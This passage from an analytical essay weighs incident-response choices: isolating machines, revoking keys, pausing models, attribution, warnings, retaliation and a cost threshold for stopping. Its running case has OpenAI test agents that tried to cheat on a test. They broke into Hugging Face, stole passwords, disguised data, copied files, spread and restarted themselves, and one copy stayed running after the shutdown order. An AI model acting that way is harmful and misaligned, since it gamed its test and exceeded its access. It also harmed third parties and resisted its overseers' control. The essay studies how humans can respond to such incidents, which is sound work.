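| **Attribute it** | Weak until organizations share evidence | Rare and slow | Partly | High | Several organizations, perhaps governments |
| **Shut down a service others depend on** | Good for the fault, weak for side effects | Rare | Partly | High | The operator, major users and perhaps a regulator |
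| **Warn the public** | Good for some risks, weak for causes | Rare | No, only correctable | Moderate | Company leaders, perhaps the authorities |
| **Retaliate** | Weak | Almost none | No | Extreme | Political leaders |

Isolating a machine means disconnecting it from the rest of the network. An engineer can often see that a machine is sending data somewhere it shouldn't, and can quickly tell whether disconnecting it stopped the traffic. Because engineers also isolate machines during ordinary faults and attacks, they can become skilled at it. They are less likely to know whether isolating one machine is enough. Hatagale reports that the agents had spread across 11 of Hugging Face's machines and could restart themselves, so disconnecting one would have achieved little.

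A credential is a password or digital key that gives access to a system, and revoking it makes it stop working. The decision to revoke a key is often straightforward because people can check whether it has leaked. If a key turns up among an attacker's files, responders can revoke it without knowing who the attacker is. A mistake usually causes some disruption while programs that use the key stop working. Hugging Face revoked the keys it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. Revoking the affected keys needs little thought, but replacing the others takes planning because replacing hundreds at once could break the company's own service. Responders also have to find out whether the attacker can make new keys, as the agents at Hugging Face could.

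Knowing when to pause a model is harder. OpenAI's staff saw strange behavior on June 27 and misread it, and few people have made this decision often enough to learn from the results. The case for pausing quickly is that if the company pauses a test unnecessarily, it loses only some time and money and can start again.

Carrying out the decision may take much longer than making it. OpenAI began stopping the test on July 19 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the same family of models. It then found one more version still running and shut that down on July 29, ten days after the alert. A manager who orders a pause should therefore expect to hear which copies have stopped and which haven't, and shouldn't assume the danger is over once the order is given.

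Whether an incident is an accident or an attack depends on intent, and the victim may have little evidence of that. The agents stole passwords, disguised their data and copied private files, as a criminal would, so Hugging Face had good reason to call the incident an attack and report it to the police. The agents had been trying to cheat on a test, which made the incident look different, but OpenAI was in a much better position than Hugging Face to know that.

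Hugging Face had to cut off access and cancel the stolen keys whatever the intent, so its staff could leave that question for later. Intent matters a great deal for punishment, though. Schneier asks why the US hasn't charged OpenAI under its computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988. A court can take months to decide intent, and having an engineer decide it in ten minutes would not make anyone safer.

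Attribution means finding out who is responsible, and it is easy to get wrong from the technical evidence alone. The agents worked from a computer that belonged to another company's customer, so an investigator who traced the break-in only that far would have blamed a bystander. Investigators also get poor feedback, because attackers seldom confess. The feedback in this case was unusually good because OpenAI matched its records with Hugging Face's and then publicly accepted that its models were behind the break-in (OpenAI, 2026). A public accusation can do lasting harm even if the accuser withdraws it, so it is harder to correct than a private suspicion.

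Shutting down a service that others depend on requires knowledge that may be spread across many organizations. OpenAI could take its software store offline by itself on July 5 because the store was internal. It had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening its investigation. A power company or payment network can't do this by itself. Its engineers may recognize the fault at once but not know which hospitals or shops have a backup. They seldom get to practice shutdowns, and restoring the service doesn't undo what happened to people while it was off.

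Some claims in a public warning are much better supported than others. On July 16, Hugging Face still didn't know who had broken in or whether the attack had affected any customer data, but it advised users to replace their access keys and check their accounts for unusual activity. That was reasonable because the advice was easy to follow and useful whoever was responsible. The announcement also led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face. A company can give protective advice early and explain the cause later, but repeated false warnings would lead people to stop following them.

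Retaliation is poorly suited to a quick decision on every criterion. It requires knowing who caused the incident and whether they meant to, leaders have almost no experience of it in AI incidents, and its victims may strike back. If a government had attacked the computer the agents were using, it would have hit someone who had nothing to do with the test. Waiting rarely makes the immediate danger worse, because responders can isolate machines and cancel keys without retaliating. The strongest argument for speed is deterrence, since a government that takes months to respond may look weak, but punishing the wrong country won't deter the one responsible.

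### When stopping is expensive

Although much of this reasoning supports stopping first and thinking afterward, stopping can be harmful and is sometimes irreversible. If an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, a sudden halt could leave each system with part of a patient's history. Switching off a machine can erase evidence held in its memory. If a human attacker is behind the incident, a visible response may prompt them to destroy data while they still have access.

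Even a pause in testing delays research, and OpenAI acknowledges in its statement that its new controls slow its work. A company under pressure from competitors may be tempted to lift such controls early, especially after several false alarms.

A simple rule shows how much the price matters. If a stop costs C whether or not the alarm is real, and a real incident would otherwise do harm H, stopping is worthwhile on average when:

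chance that the alarm is real > C ÷ H

Suppose an uncontrolled agent could do $1 million of damage. If pausing a test costs $10,000, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real incident is above 1 percent. If the agent handles a delivery company's orders and stopping it would cost $600,000, they should stop it only when the chance is above 60 percent. Pausing unless staff can rule out danger is a good rule for the test, but it could do more harm than good at the delivery company.

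The formula assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If stopping prevents only a quarter of it, perhaps because other copies of the agent keep running, the threshold for the test rises from 1 to 4 percent. At the delivery company, stopping would cost $600,000 and prevent at most $250,000 of damage, so stopping wouldn't be worthwhile even if the alarm were known to be real. Money is also a poor measure of some harms, and nobody can estimate these chances precisely during an incident. The calculation is more useful beforehand, when a team can decide which systems to stop on suspicion alone.

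Engineers can also make stopping an agent less disruptive. For example, they could block an agent that handles orders from deleting records or contacting outside computers while it continues to take new orders. OpenAI is building tools that can halt work by type of agent or test, and it plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. With such tools, the person on call could stop the part that looks dangerous without deciding whether to stop everything.
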